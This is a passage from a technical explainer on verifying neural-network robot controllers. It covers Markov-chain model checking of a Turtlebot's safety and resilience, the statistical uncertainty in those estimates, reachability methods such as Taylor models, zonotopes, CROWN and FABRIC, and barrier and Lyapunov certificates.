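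which gives x = 0.175 and y = 0.267. Safety is 1 − x. Robustness is 1 − y, because in a Markov chain it makes no difference how the robot got into B.

Robustness and resilience are conditional probabilities, each a ratio of two probabilities. A PRISM query such as P=? [ F "error" ] returns one probability, so an engineer can run two queries and divide the results. Storm's query-language guide, *Properties*, describes how to compute a conditional probability with a single query. The query P=? [ F "done" || F "critical" ] returns the probability that the robot finishes, given that it becomes critical at some point.

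Detection is the hardest of the five to express as a formula. The chain records how close the robot is to an obstacle and whether the mission is over, but not whether the controller has detected the obstacle. Detection therefore has to be inferred from what the robot does next, which cannot distinguish a robot that detected the obstacle and avoided it from one that turned away by chance.

### What happened to the Turtlebot

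Further training stabilised the Turtlebot's resilience and detection but did not improve them. This is unsurprising if the reward is mostly for reaching the target, because how the robot recovers from a difficult situation then has little effect on its score. A designer who wants better resilience probably has to include it in the training objective.

Dong and colleagues also raised the sensor noise from 0.1 to 2.0, which is one way to approximate the gap between a simulator and a real robot. Safety and robustness fell, as expected. Resilience seemed to rise, partly because that measure excludes runs that crashed.

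Suppose that of 100 runs that become critical, 70 return to safety and finish, 20 finish while still close to an obstacle, and 10 crash. Resilience is 70/90, or 78%. With more noise, 60 return to safety and finish, 5 finish close to an obstacle, and 35 crash. Resilience rises to 60/65, or 92%, although fewer runs return to safety and more than three times as many crash. Robustness falls from 90% to 65%. An engineer who chose between controllers by resilience alone would pick the more dangerous one.

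*EnnCore* (2022), slides by Dong, Zhao and Huang for a workshop on AI safety, lists trade-offs between properties among its findings. Some of these trade-offs may be real. For example, a controller that keeps well clear of obstacles could be safer overall but have less practice at recovering from dangerous situations. But a conditional measure can also move in the opposite direction to safety without any trade-off in the controller's behavior, only because the denominator contains a different set of runs. Publishing the number of runs behind each fraction would help readers distinguish these two cases.

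### How uncertain the estimates are

The study's figures were stable with about 300 or more sampled runs. The slides therefore describe the analysis as insensitive to sample size, though they also list building accurate Markov chains from fewer samples as an open challenge.

A crash-rate estimate that stops changing as runs are added is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. After 300 runs, ten more can change the share of crashed runs by only about three percentage points, even if all ten crash, so the estimate would level off for any controller. If a controller crashes once in 1,000 missions, there is a 74% chance that 300 runs contain no crash, in which case the estimate would stay at zero throughout.

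Dong and colleagues gave no confidence intervals, and the example shows why they matter. Its crash probability of 0.1 came from 10 crashes in 100 critical steps, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0.055 to 0.174. The table below keeps the probability of staying in B at 0.2, so a higher crash probability means a lower probability of returning to N.

| Crash probability from B | Safety | Robustness |
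| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.055 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.825 | 0.733 |
| 0.174 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

So the third decimal of 0.825 is meaningless, and the second is doubtful. If the requirement were a safety of at least 0.8, we could not tell from this log whether the controller meets it. With 100 crashes in 1,000 critical steps, the interval for safety would shrink to about 0.80 to 0.85. Ten times the data makes the interval roughly a third as wide.

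The problem is worse if none of the 100 critical steps ended in a crash. The estimated crash probability would then be 0, the chain would contain no path to C, and a model checker would report a safety of exactly 1. But 100 steps without a crash are also compatible, at the 95% level, with a crash probability of 3% per critical step, which puts safety at about 0.94. The reported safety of 1 looks like a proof, but it depends entirely on the absence of crashes in the log.

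Intervals are a better input than single numbers, and PRISM accepts them for Markov chains as well as for MDPs. However, the intervals need to hold jointly. If a chain has 20 estimated probabilities with independent 95% intervals, all 20 intervals contain their true values only 36% of the time. Using 99.75% intervals would guarantee 95% for the whole set, but wider intervals also widen the resulting range for the probability of safety. The intervals make sense only if the underlying probabilities are fairly constant from run to run.

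### What the chain adds to counting crashes

Counting the missions that ended without a crash is a simpler way to estimate safety, and it gives the same answer. In the example, a mission has 1.75 critical steps on average, so 100 critical steps correspond to about 57 missions. Ten of these crashed, so the estimate is 47/57, or 0.825.

The chain's estimate agrees with the observed frequency because a chain built from transition counts reproduces the average number of steps that the logged runs spent in each state. Multiplying the critical steps per mission by the crashes per critical step cancels the critical steps and gives the crashes per mission. This holds for any log of complete runs from the same start, even if the robot's behavior is not Markov, as long as mission endings are counted as transitions. The chain also adds little precision. Its 95% interval for the probability of success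 is 0.73 to 0.90, compared with 0.71 to 0.90 when the interval is calculated directly from 47 successes in 57 missions.

Engineers can use the chain to estimate safety under conditions that the log doesn't cover. For example, if missions were five times as long, so that the chance of ending after each step dropped from 0.05 to 0.01, they could calculate a safety of 0.47 without recording any long runs. They could also calculate how safety would change if a better sensor halved the crash probability in B. These estimates rely on the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the current one.

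Gross and Spieker also require the Markov property when checking controllers against a given model, but there the modeller can ensure it by including everything relevant in the state. A chain over risk levels leaves out most of the state. Two robots 20 centimetres from a wall are both in B, even if one is driving straight at the wall and the other away from it. Speed also matters, as in the earlier example of the car that is already going too fast to brake in time.

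The chain implies that out of 1,000 missions, 655 become critical at some point and 175 crash, which gives a robustness of 1 − 175/655, or 0.733. But suppose half the missions take place in open rooms and half in cluttered ones, so that the critical steps are concentrated in 400 missions, and the same 175 crash. Safety is unchanged, but robustness is really 1 − 175/400, or 0.56. The transition frequencies could be identical in both cases, and the logs could differ only in the order of events. The chain gets robustness wrong because it uses the same state N for a robot in an open room and a robot in a cluttered one.

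Engineers can test for this problem in the log. If the chain is Markov, the crash frequency should be the same for critical steps that follow a safe step and for those that follow another critical step. If it is 5% for the first group and 30% for the second, distance alone is not enough to define the state. Adding heading, speed or the previous level to the state makes the chain describe the robot better, but the estimates of its probabilities get worse because the data are divided among more states. Splitting B by two headings and three speeds divides its 100 critical steps among six states, which leaves an average of about 17 steps and fewer than two crashes in each.

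A second assumption is that the mission ends independently of the risk level. This is doubtful for a navigating robot, whose mission ends when it reaches the target. The target may stand against a wall, and the robot makes little progress while it is avoiding obstacles. In the example, the assumption has little effect on the result. If missions could end only on steps that finish in N, with the same 5% chance, safety would be 0.80 instead of 0.825. If every mission lasted exactly 20 steps, it would be 0.81. These differences are much smaller than the statistical uncertainty from 100 critical steps. They could be larger on another robot, which is easy to check by comparing the chain's safety with the observed share of crash-free runs.

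The frequencies also apply only to the conditions in which the runs were recorded. The robot behaves differently at each noise level, so each level needs its own chain and its own runs. The slides list verification in an unknown environment as another open challenge, which counting alone does not solve. The same group later used a different method for an underwater robot, weighting local proofs by how often each situation occurs.

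### Why nobody computed recovery

The study reports no results for recovery. Dong and colleagues explained that the model checkers could not handle the recovery formula, which expresses the expected number of steps until one event has followed another.

The software was probably not the obstacle, at least in PRISM. Dave Parker, one of PRISM's developers, announced expected rewards for such formulas on Markov chains as a new feature of version 4.4, released in July 2017. The formulas belong to the co-safe fragment of linear temporal logic, which means that a finite part of a run is enough to satisfy them, whatever happens afterwards. The PRISM manual page *Reward-based properties* gives the example `R=? [ F (goal=1 & F goal=2) ]`, which has the same shape as the recovery formula. Storm's guide lists only simpler reward formulas, such as the expected reward until the system reaches a given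 set of states, so a software limitation is a more plausible explanation for Storm.

The formula has a more serious problem. By the study's definition, an expected reward is infinite if some runs never reach the target. PRISM follows the same convention because a run that never reaches the target usually accumulates reward forever. In the example, only 54% of missions become critical and then return to safety. The others finish without ever becoming critical, crash, or end while the robot is still close to an obstacle. Expected recovery is therefore infinite, and it would be infinite for any controller with any chance of never being in danger, including a perfect one. PRISM's manual suggests first checking whether the probability of reaching the target is 1, which would have exposed the problem here.

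A conditional expectation fixes this by averaging only over the runs in which the robot recovers. For Markov chains, as Joachim Klein explained to a PRISM user, it is enough to rescale the transition probabilities according to the chance of meeting the condition, then compute the reward as usual. Baier, Klein and colleagues had introduced this kind of transformation in *Computing Conditional Probabilities in Markovian Models Efficiently*. An extension of PRISM supports conditional rewards for Markov chains. MDPs are much harder because the choice of action affects both the reward and the chance of meeting the condition, but fixing the controller removes these choices and leaves a Markov chain.

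In the example, a critical robot has a probability of 0.821 of returning to N. To condition on its return, one multiplies each transition out of B by the chance of returning from where it leads, and divides by 0.821:

- To N: 0.665 × 1 / 0.821 = 0.81
- To B: 0.19 × 0.821 / 0.821 = 0.19
- To C or D: 0

The robot leaves B with probability 0.81 at each step, so a successful recovery takes 1/0.81, or about 1.23 steps.

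Counting from the start of the mission would give 8.1 steps, of which 6.9 pass before the robot enters a critical state. A controller that avoided critical states for longer would then appear to recover more slowly, so the count should include only critical steps.

Even the corrected figure has the same weakness as resilience, because it leaves out the runs that crash. Neither it nor the chance of recovery is much use alone. If the crash probability from B triples to 0.3 and the probability of staying in B remains 0.2, a successful recovery still takes 1.23 steps on average, but the chance of recovery falls from 82% to 59%.

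PRISM also offers a total reward, which adds up a quantity over the whole run and needs no target. PRISM 4.11 extended its support for this type of query. Counting critical steps this way gives a finite total of 1.75 per mission. But a crash also ends the critical steps, so with a crash probability of 0.3 the total falls to 1.31, and the worse controller again looks better.

### Learned abstractions with error bounds

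Dong and colleagues chose their risk levels by hand, and their method does not measure how much information this choice loses. A neural network can learn the grouping instead. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and approximately reconstructs the input from that code. In the variational and Wasserstein auto-encoded MDPs developed by Delgrange and colleagues, these codes are the states of a finite MDP, and the network also learns the transition probabilities between them. A model checker can then analyse this MDP together with a simplified controller that acts on the codes. The variational and Wasserstein versions differ in how they measure the mismatch between the learned model and the data during training.

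An attraction of this approach is that the mismatch between the learned chain and the real robot can be quantified and used to bound the error in the model checker's answer. In a simplified version of the argument, the learned probabilities in every state differ from the true ones by at most ε in total variation, meaning that the predicted probability of any event on the next step is off by at most ε. Runs of the learned chain and the real robot can then be paired so that they diverge with probability at most ε per step. A mission lasts at most 20 steps on average, so their crash probabilities differ by at most 20ε.

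With ε = 0.001, the error in the safety probability is at most two percentage points. With ε = 0.01, it could be as much as 20 points, which is too loose for almost any requirement. The bound grows in proportion to mission length.

In practice, one can only estimate ε from data, as an average over the states the robot visited. This average can be small even if the model is badly wrong about states the robot rarely visits. For example, if the robot is in a certain corridor on one step in 1,000, the model could be completely wrong about that corridor and the average would rise by only 0.001.

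*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that, after training mostly in the main corridor, discovers a rarely used shortcut with a high reward. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has no data about the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange concedes that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often static, because they assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored state space. A controller that is still learning breaks the first assumption as soon as its behavior changes. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimate as new data comes in and marking such routes as uncertified until there is enough data.

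This is a research agenda, and Delgrange presents no experiments. One part of it has theoretical support from recent work on safe policy improvement, which accepts a change to a controller only if it improves the controller under every model that fits the data. Researchers have extended the theory to deep networks, but according to Delgrange, no practical algorithms yet use the learned model to choose actions. Nazeri and colleagues' interval MDPs are closer to a working tool, though not one for checking trained networks.

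Delgrange also suggests that a language model could write a PRISM program to model an unfamiliar environment, then revise it after Storm checks it. This might save a lot of modelling work, but the program's probabilities would still need checking against recorded runs, and they would have the same kind of uncertainty as the crash probability in B.

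## Computing every state the robot can reach

Reachability analysis needs no transition probabilities, so it does not depend on how many crashes a log contains. The hard part is keeping the over-approximations small. A careless method can produce an over-approximation 59,000 times as wide as the true set after ten steps.

### One control step at a time

A digital controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command constant in between. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the loop that most reachability tools share. Starting from the initial set, the software does the following for each interval:

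1. It encloses all commands the network can give for states in the current set.
2. It encloses all states the robot can pass through during the interval under those commands. This enclosure is called a flowpipe.
3. It takes the enclosure of the states at the end of the interval as the new current set.

When the computation reaches the time horizon, the software checks that no stored enclosure touches the unsafe set. To verify that the robot reaches the goal, it checks that the enclosure at some moment lies entirely inside the goal set, because a partial overlap would not prove that the robot gets there.

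*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows by induction why this is sound. The first set contains every true starting state. If the set at one step contains every true state, then the enclosure of its successors contains every true successor. The argument does not limit how much larger the enclosure can be than the set of true successors.

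### Why separate intervals fail

Suppose a robot's position x starts between 0.8 and 1.2, the network outputs u = −x, and the next position is x + 0.5u, so the position halves at every step. Software that stores only a range for each quantity records x in [0.8, 1.2] and u in [−1.2, −0.8]. It then computes that the next position lies between 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. But a next position of 0.2 would require the robot to be at 0.8 while the network responds to a position of 1.2, which cannot happen.

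| Step | True range | True width | Computed range | Computed width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.55 to 0.8 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.0008 to 0.0012 | 0.0004 | −11.5 to 11.5 | 23 |

The true width halves at each step, while the computed width grows by a factor of 1.5. If there were a wall at −0.1, the analysis would become inconclusive at the second step, even though the robot never goes below 0.

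The loss disappears if the software stores u as a function of x. It can then simplify x + 0.5(−x) to 0.5x before calculating any range, which gives exactly 0.4 to 0.6. After ten steps the position is x₀/1024, where x₀ is the starting position, and the range is about 0.0004 wide.

A real network is not exactly linear, so the software needs an error term. Suppose u = −x + e, with e anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01 at each step. The width now halves and then grows by 0.01 at every step, so it settles near 0.02. The total error stays small because the robot's motion shrinks earlier errors at each step.

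Boxes cause a second kind of loss, called the wrapping effect. Suppose the state has two coordinates, each between −1 and 1, and every step rotates the state by 45 degrees. The rotated square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. After eight steps the true set is the original square again, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

According to Wang and colleagues, early tools that combined interval bounds on the network with a separate solver for the physics had large errors, mainly because they ignored how the network and the physics interact. The methods below track more of that interaction, with different trade-offs.

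### Polynomials with an error interval

A Taylor model is a polynomial p together with an error interval I. It encloses a function f if f(z) lies in p(z) + I for every z in the domain. If the variables are the coordinates of the starting state, the polynomial describes how the current state depends on the starting state, which preserves the dependence between the state x and the control input u.

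The software calculates with these pairs much as it would with numbers. For example, it can multiply (1 − 0.5x², ±0.1) by (x + 0.1x⁴, ±0.2) for x between −1 and 1, keeping terms up to order 4:

- The polynomials multiply to x − 0.5x³ + 0.1x⁴ − 0.05x⁶. The last term is above order 4, so it moves to the error interval, where it contributes −0.05 to 0.
- The first polynomial lies between 0.5 and 1, so its product with the second error is at most 0.2 in size.
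- The second polynomial lies between −0.9 and 1.1, so its product with the first error is at most 0.11 in size.
- The two errors multiply to at most 0.02 in size.

The result is x − 0.5x³ + 0.1x⁴ with error interval [−0.38, 0.33]. At x = 1, the original polynomials equal 0.5 and 1.1, so their product is 0.55. The new polynomial equals 0.6 there, and the dropped term accounts for the difference of 0.05.

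The factors had error intervals 0.2 and 0.4 wide, and their product has one 0.71 wide. This growth is the main weakness of Taylor models, and it happens because the error interval does not record where its contents came from. Another weakness is that the number of terms grows quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of order 4 has up to 70 coefficients in four variables and up to 1,820 in twelve, the largest number of state variables in Wang and colleagues' benchmarks.

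*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) slowed the growth of the errors by keeping them in symbolic form through the network's linear operations. In the rotation example, this amounts to combining the eight rotations first and applying the result to the original square once, which avoids the wrapping effect.

Taylor expansions also need derivatives, and the common activation function ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, has no derivative at zero. For such functions, POLAR uses Bernstein polynomials, which need only the function's values at evenly spaced points. For inputs between −1 and 1, ReLU's degree-2 Bernstein polynomial is ((x + 1)/2)². It is never below ReLU and at most 0.25 above it, so the error interval is [−0.25, 0].

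ReachNN, a tool from 2019, used Bernstein polynomials to approximate the whole network at once, which required a grid of samples over all inputs. With degree 4 in every input, a network with two inputs needs 25 samples, and the Turtlebot's network with nine inputs would need almost two million. POLAR approximates one neuron at a time, so each Bernstein polynomial has a single variable, but errors can then build up from layer to layer.

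### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope describes a set by a centre and a list of directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. The robot's starting position in the first example is x = 1 + 0.2a, with a between −1 and 1. The command is u = −1 − 0.2a, and the next position is 0.5 + 0.1a. The shared coefficient a keeps x and u linked. Linear operations on zonotopes, including rotations, are exact and take little compute.

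Nonlinear operations are a problem for ordinary zonotopes. The square of x is 1 + 0.4a + 0.04a², which is not linear in a, so an ordinary zonotope has to replace 0.04a² with 0.02 + 0.02b, where b is a new, independent coefficient. A polynomial zonotope can store the a² term, so it can represent curved sets exactly. The tool CORA uses polynomial zonotopes.

However, the method's list of terms keeps growing. In Xie and Alanwar's tests on image and pattern classifiers, each layer of 200 neurons added about 200 new terms. Tools limit the list by merging small terms into a box, but this loses the links between them.

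Star sets, which the tool NNV uses, add linear constraints on the coefficients. This suits ReLU networks because when a neuron's input can be either positive or negative, the software can split the star exactly into two, one where the output is 0 and one where it equals the input. But nine such neurons can produce up to 512 stars, so larger networks require an approximation that keeps a single star and allows some error.

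Wang and colleagues distinguish tools that enclose only the range of reachable states, such as CORA and NNV, from those that enclose the function that maps the starting state to the current one, such as POLAR. The range tools can reuse well-tested software for the network and the physics, and they do well on simple cases, but they accumulate more error when the set of starting states is large or the physics is strongly nonlinear. Tracking the function usually gives tighter enclosures but takes more computation.

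### Straight lines and integer variables

Linear bound propagation encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines. If a ReLU's input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output lies below u(x − l)/(u − l) and above αx, for any α from 0 to 1. The software starts at the network's output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has linear lower and upper bounds in terms of the network's input.

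A small network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, shows the benefit. For x between −1 and 1, separate intervals give each neuron a range of 0 to 1 and the sum a range of 0 to 2. The upper lines for the two neurons are 0.5 + 0.5x and 0.5 − 0.5x, which add up to 1, the true maximum, because the x terms cancel.

CROWN is the best-known method of this kind. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that one pass takes about as long as calculating a gradient during training, and that graphics processors can handle tens of thousands of regions at once. The method trades accuracy for speed, since a single pair of lines fits a kinked or curved function poorly over a wide range.

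The same calculation can include the physics. Bounding x + 0.5u as one expression removes the loss in the first example, but the wrapping effect remains if the software stores the result of each step as a box. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) combines CROWN bounds on the controller with Taylor models of the physics, so that the two share one representation.

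Mixed-integer encodings represent ReLU networks without any approximation. For a neuron whose input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uz, y ≤ x − l(1 − z),

where z is 0 or 1. With z = 1 these constraints force y = x, and with z = 0 they force y = 0. The tool OVERT adds piecewise linear bounds on the physics, and an optimisation solver then finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable. If the solver handles several steps together, it also keeps the links between steps.

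In the worst case, the time doubles with every undecided neuron. A network with 600 hidden neurons can need up to 6,000 binary variables over ten steps, one for each undecided neuron at each step. The encoding also requires piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, so it cannot represent a smooth activation such as tanh exactly.

### Splitting the problem

Splitting the initial set into pieces tightens each of these enclosures, just as halving the input range did for the two-neuron network. The property is proved for the whole set once it has been proved for every piece.

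Splitting can substitute for keeping quantities linked, but it takes much more computation. In the interval example, the computed width after ten steps is 58 times the starting width. Getting it below 0.1 for each piece would take 231 pieces, and every further step would multiply that number by 1.5. In four dimensions, cutting every axis the same way would produce almost three billion pieces, while the symbolic method needs only one.

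Branch-and-bound calculates bounds for a region and cuts it in two only if they don't prove the property, then repeats the process on each half. Li and colleagues describe a rule for choosing the cut that multiplies the region's width in each direction by the slope of the linear bound in that direction, then cuts the direction with the largest product. For a lower bound of 5x₁ + 0.1x₂ on a region 1 wide in x₁ and 10 wide in x₂, the products are 5 and 1, so the rule cuts x₁ even though x₂ is wider.

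The software can also split on a neuron, treating positive and negative inputs as separate cases, so that the ReLU is exactly linear in each. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues extend this to the whole closed loop with CLIPPER, a tool that can split both neurons and the bounds on the physics.

Li and colleagues recommend first searching quickly for counterexamples, then computing bounds in a single pass, and using branch-and-bound only if neither step settles the question.

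### Working backwards from the obstacle

The analysis can also start from the unsafe set and enclose the states that lead into it. If this enclosure contains no initial state, the robot is safe up to the horizon.

With disturbances, a backward set can contain either the states that may enter the target or the states that must enter it. Suppose the robot moves from position x to 0.5x + e, where the disturbance e is between −0.1 and 0.1, and the target is the range 0.5 to 1. From x = 1.5 the robot lands between 0.65 and 0.85, so it always ends up in the target. From x = 2 it lands between 0.9 and 1.1, so it may miss. The states that may enter the target run from 0.8 to 2.2, and those that must enter it run from 1.2 to 1.8.

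To check that the robot avoids an obstacle, we use the may-set, and an enclosure of it can be too large but not too small. To check that the robot reaches a goal, we use the must-set, where the approximation can leave out states but can't add any. If the software included x = 2 in the must-set, it would wrongly report that the robot is certain to arrive there, when a disturbance could prevent it.

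Backward sets are difficult to compute because the states that could lead to the target are not known in advance. The software has to start with the entire operating domain, where its bounds on the network and physics are loose. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) enclose the may-set in a box, use that box as the new domain, and recalculate the bounds, repeating these steps until the box hardly shrinks. On a six-variable model of an aircraft's orientation, the final box for five backward steps was almost 3,000 times smaller by volume than an earlier tool's box, and took less time to compute.

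Their most successful method for must-sets samples points and keeps those that provably enter the target. It then fits a large box among them and runs a forward analysis to confirm that the whole box enters the target. The method took about two to three minutes for a simple car model and about an hour and a half for the aircraft.

FABRIC runs the analysis forward for most of the horizon and backward for the last few steps. The backward part is short because a backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one. If the final forward set lies inside the must-set of the goal, the robot reaches the goal. If no forward set touches the obstacle and the final one does not overlap the obstacle's may-sets, the robot avoids the obstacle.

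Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with forward analysis alone on three benchmarks. The table gives the results for the largest network in each. One forward run checks both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| System | State variables | Steps (forward + backward) | Forward only | FABRIC, reach goal | FABRIC, avoid obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart with an actuator (TORA) | 4 | 15 + 5 | 3 s | 17 s | 9 s |
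| Car (unicycle model) | 4 | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Aircraft orientation | 6 | 8 + 2 | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

For the car, FABRIC verified both properties 3.7 times as fast as the forward run, and about 2.2 times as fast with the two smaller networks. On the cart it was slower because the problem was already easy. On the aircraft it was faster only for the avoid property, and checking both properties took about twice as long as the forward run. Backward analysis is therefore worth trying on a hard problem, but it isn't guaranteed to be faster.

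These controllers learned by imitating a conventional optimising controller rather than by trial and error. The verification method works for either kind of training because it needs only the weights of a fully connected ReLU network. The run times could differ, though, since networks trained in different ways may have different numbers of undecided neurons.

### Controllers with memory

A recurrent network's output depends on its internal memory of earlier readings as well as the current reading, so the reachable set has to include the contents of that memory. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes this set with hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes with linear constraints and additional coefficients that can only be −1 or 1. Each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative adds one of these coefficients,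 and the resulting set is exact.

The software stores pairs of a starting state and the state t steps later. Restricting the first state to the initial set gives the forward reachable set. Restricting the second state to an unsafe region gives the backward reachable set, which contains every starting state that leads to that region t steps later.

The user can limit the number of two-valued coefficients. The software then approximates the remaining neurons, which are those with the smallest triangles, by replacing the kinked graph of each ReLU with the triangle around it. For inputs between l and u, the triangle's area is −lu/2, so a neuron with inputs between −0.1 and 2 (area 0.1) is a better one to approximate than a neuron with inputs between −1 and 1 (area 0.5), even though its range is slightly wider.

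Zhang and Xu tested the method on two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables and five time steps of 0.1 seconds. The controller had eight memory units. By the last step, nine ReLUs were undecided, so the exact set had nine two-valued coefficients. Using only two such coefficients gave a larger set that contained it. The backward analysis also found initial states from which the carts entered a chosen unsafe region.

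However, Zhang and Xu model the carts with a recurrent network trained on data from the equations of motion. The computed sets are exact for that network but could miss states that the real carts can reach. The example is also tiny, and Zhang and Xu give no run times.

### Enclosing larger initial sets

Raising the order of a Taylor model makes it more accurate on small sets but can make it less accurate on wide ones, because a Taylor expansion converges only within a certain distance of the point it is built around. For the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and is common in neural networks, this distance is π when the expansion is centred at 0. The distance is limited by points in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. Making the sigmoid ten times as steep reduces the distance to a tenth.

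A Chebyshev polynomial approximation is fitted to the whole interval, so it has no such limit. Xie and Alanwar compared the largest errors of three kinds of polynomial for the sigmoid between −4 and 4:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.00000000006 |

They then compared Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials in otherwise identical software that used polynomial zonotopes. On the TORA cart with its published initial set, both methods proved the requirement, and their enclosures agreed to eight digits. The methods differed when the initial set was much larger. With a sigmoid controller and degree 4, the Taylor enclosures lasted all ten steps for initial sets up to 76 times the published width, and the Chebyshev enclosures up to 102 times. With a tanh controller, the factors were 108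 for Taylor and 181 for Chebyshev.

At 82 times the published width, the two enclosures were nearly the same size for five steps. The Taylor enclosure was 1.7 times as large as the other after seven steps and 3.6 times as large after nine, and then it exceeded the limit. Each time the cart passed through the steep part of the sigmoid, the existing error grew. Doubling the Taylor degree to 8 did not help.

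These factors overstate the practical gain. Under the published safety requirement that every state variable stay between −2 and 2, the two methods could handle equally large initial sets. For larger sets, the cart's true motion came too close to these limits for a better polynomial to help. Chebyshev polynomials also made no difference for a ReLU controller. They are most useful for smooth activations, wide initial sets and requirements that the true motion meets with some margin.

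Splitting the initial set can close much of the gap between the Taylor and Chebyshev methods. On an oscillator with nonlinear damping, the Taylor method needed two pieces where the Chebyshev method needed one, and four where the Chebyshev method needed three. Both methods also suffered from the wrapping effect. On some systems the true reachable set shrank to a point, but both enclosures blew up because the software wrapped part of the set in a box after every step.

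### What a finished proof covers

FABRIC's car benchmark shows how specific a finished proof is. The proof covers 50 steps of 0.2 seconds. The car starts in a square 0.05 units wide, with a heading known to within 0.01 radians and a speed between 1.5 and 1.51. The only disturbance is a change in acceleration of at most 0.0001. The modelled car is proved to avoid the obstacle and reach the goal for every start and every disturbance within these limits.

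The proof applies only to a car that starts inside the small square. The benchmark's operating domain is 24 units wide in both directions, so covering all positions and headings for that one narrow range of speeds would take about 145 million proofs with initial sets of this size.

The model also checks the car's position only at the 50 time steps. At its starting speed, the car moves 0.3 units between checks, and the obstacle is a square 0.4 units wide. The car could clip a corner of the obstacle between two checks without violating the property. Flowpipes avoid this problem because they enclose the whole path. Xie and Alanwar also prove their results for a model that moves in discrete steps, and they describe the extra error bounds that a proof about continuous motion would need.

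An inconclusive result is not evidence that a system is unsafe. Xie and Alanwar ran verification tasks on six simple systems without neural controllers, all of which were safe in 50,000 simulated runs. They proved none of the systems safe with interval arithmetic, three with Taylor polynomials, and five with Chebyshev polynomials. The additional proofs came entirely from tighter enclosures, since the systems and requirements stayed the same. Results for the sixth system, a pendulum, were inconclusive with all three methods.

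After an inconclusive result, an engineer can try a tighter method, split the initial set, or search for a starting state that actually leads to a crash. Backward sets can narrow that search.

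## Certificates that hold for unlimited time

Forward reachability analysis computes a new enclosing set for every step, so a proof for 2,000 steps needs 2,000 sets, and the errors can grow from one set to the next. A certificate replaces this sequence with a single function of the state. If the function satisfies a few inequalities, the robot is safe at every later time, and checking them involves at most one step of the closed loop.

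In the previous section, wrapping the rotating square in a box at every step made the enclosure 16 times too wide after eight steps. The function B(x) = x₁² + x₂², the squared distance from the origin, gives a bound that doesn't grow. It is at most 2 on the starting square, where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and a rotation doesn't change it, so the state never gets further than √2, or about 1.41, from the origin.

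### One step, checked everywhere

B is an example of a barrier certificate. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, state the conditions for discrete time with three thresholds γ ≤ δ < η:

- Every initial state has B(x) ≤ γ.
- Every unsafe state has B(x) ≥ η.
- Whenever B(x) ≤ δ, the next state also has B ≤ δ, whatever the disturbance.

For the rotating square, γ and δ are both 2. If the nearest obstacle is at a distance of 1.5, η is 2.25.

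Every run starts in a state with B ≤ δ. The one-step condition guarantees that from any such state, the next state also has B ≤ δ, so B never rises above δ during the run. Unsafe states have B above δ, so no run reaches them. The argument fails if the check misses even a small part of the region where B ≤ δ, because a run could leave the region from there. The software therefore has to check states that the robot may never visit, which reachability analysis can ignore.

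In theory, every safe system has a barrier certificate. The function that equals 0 on every state the robot can ever reach and 1 on all others meets all the conditions. But writing it down requires the exact reachable set, which is usually impossible to compute. The function also jumps from 0 to 1, and a network with continuous activations can only approximate a jump. Engineers therefore need a function that is simple enough to find and check.

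### Proving that the robot settles

A robot that circles forever can satisfy a barrier certificate. To prove that a robot converges to a goal state x*, such as a pendulum standing upright, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which satisfies two conditions:

- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in the region.
- V(next(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) for a fixed κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.1, V falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps.

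The conditions only need to hold in a region that the robot cannot leave. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) builds such a region, S, from the states in a box where V(x) is below a threshold ρ. The verifier must show that from every state in S, V decreases as required and the next state is still in the box. The next state then also has V below ρ, so it is in S. S is a certified part of the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the robot converges to the goal.

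Earlier methods required V to decrease everywhere in the box, then certified only the largest level set of V that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues give an example in which every step shrinks a two-dimensional state by 10% and V is the squared distance from the goal. The whole square is safe to certify, but the older methods certify only the circle inside it, which covers 79% of the area. In six dimensions, the ball would fill 8% of the cube.

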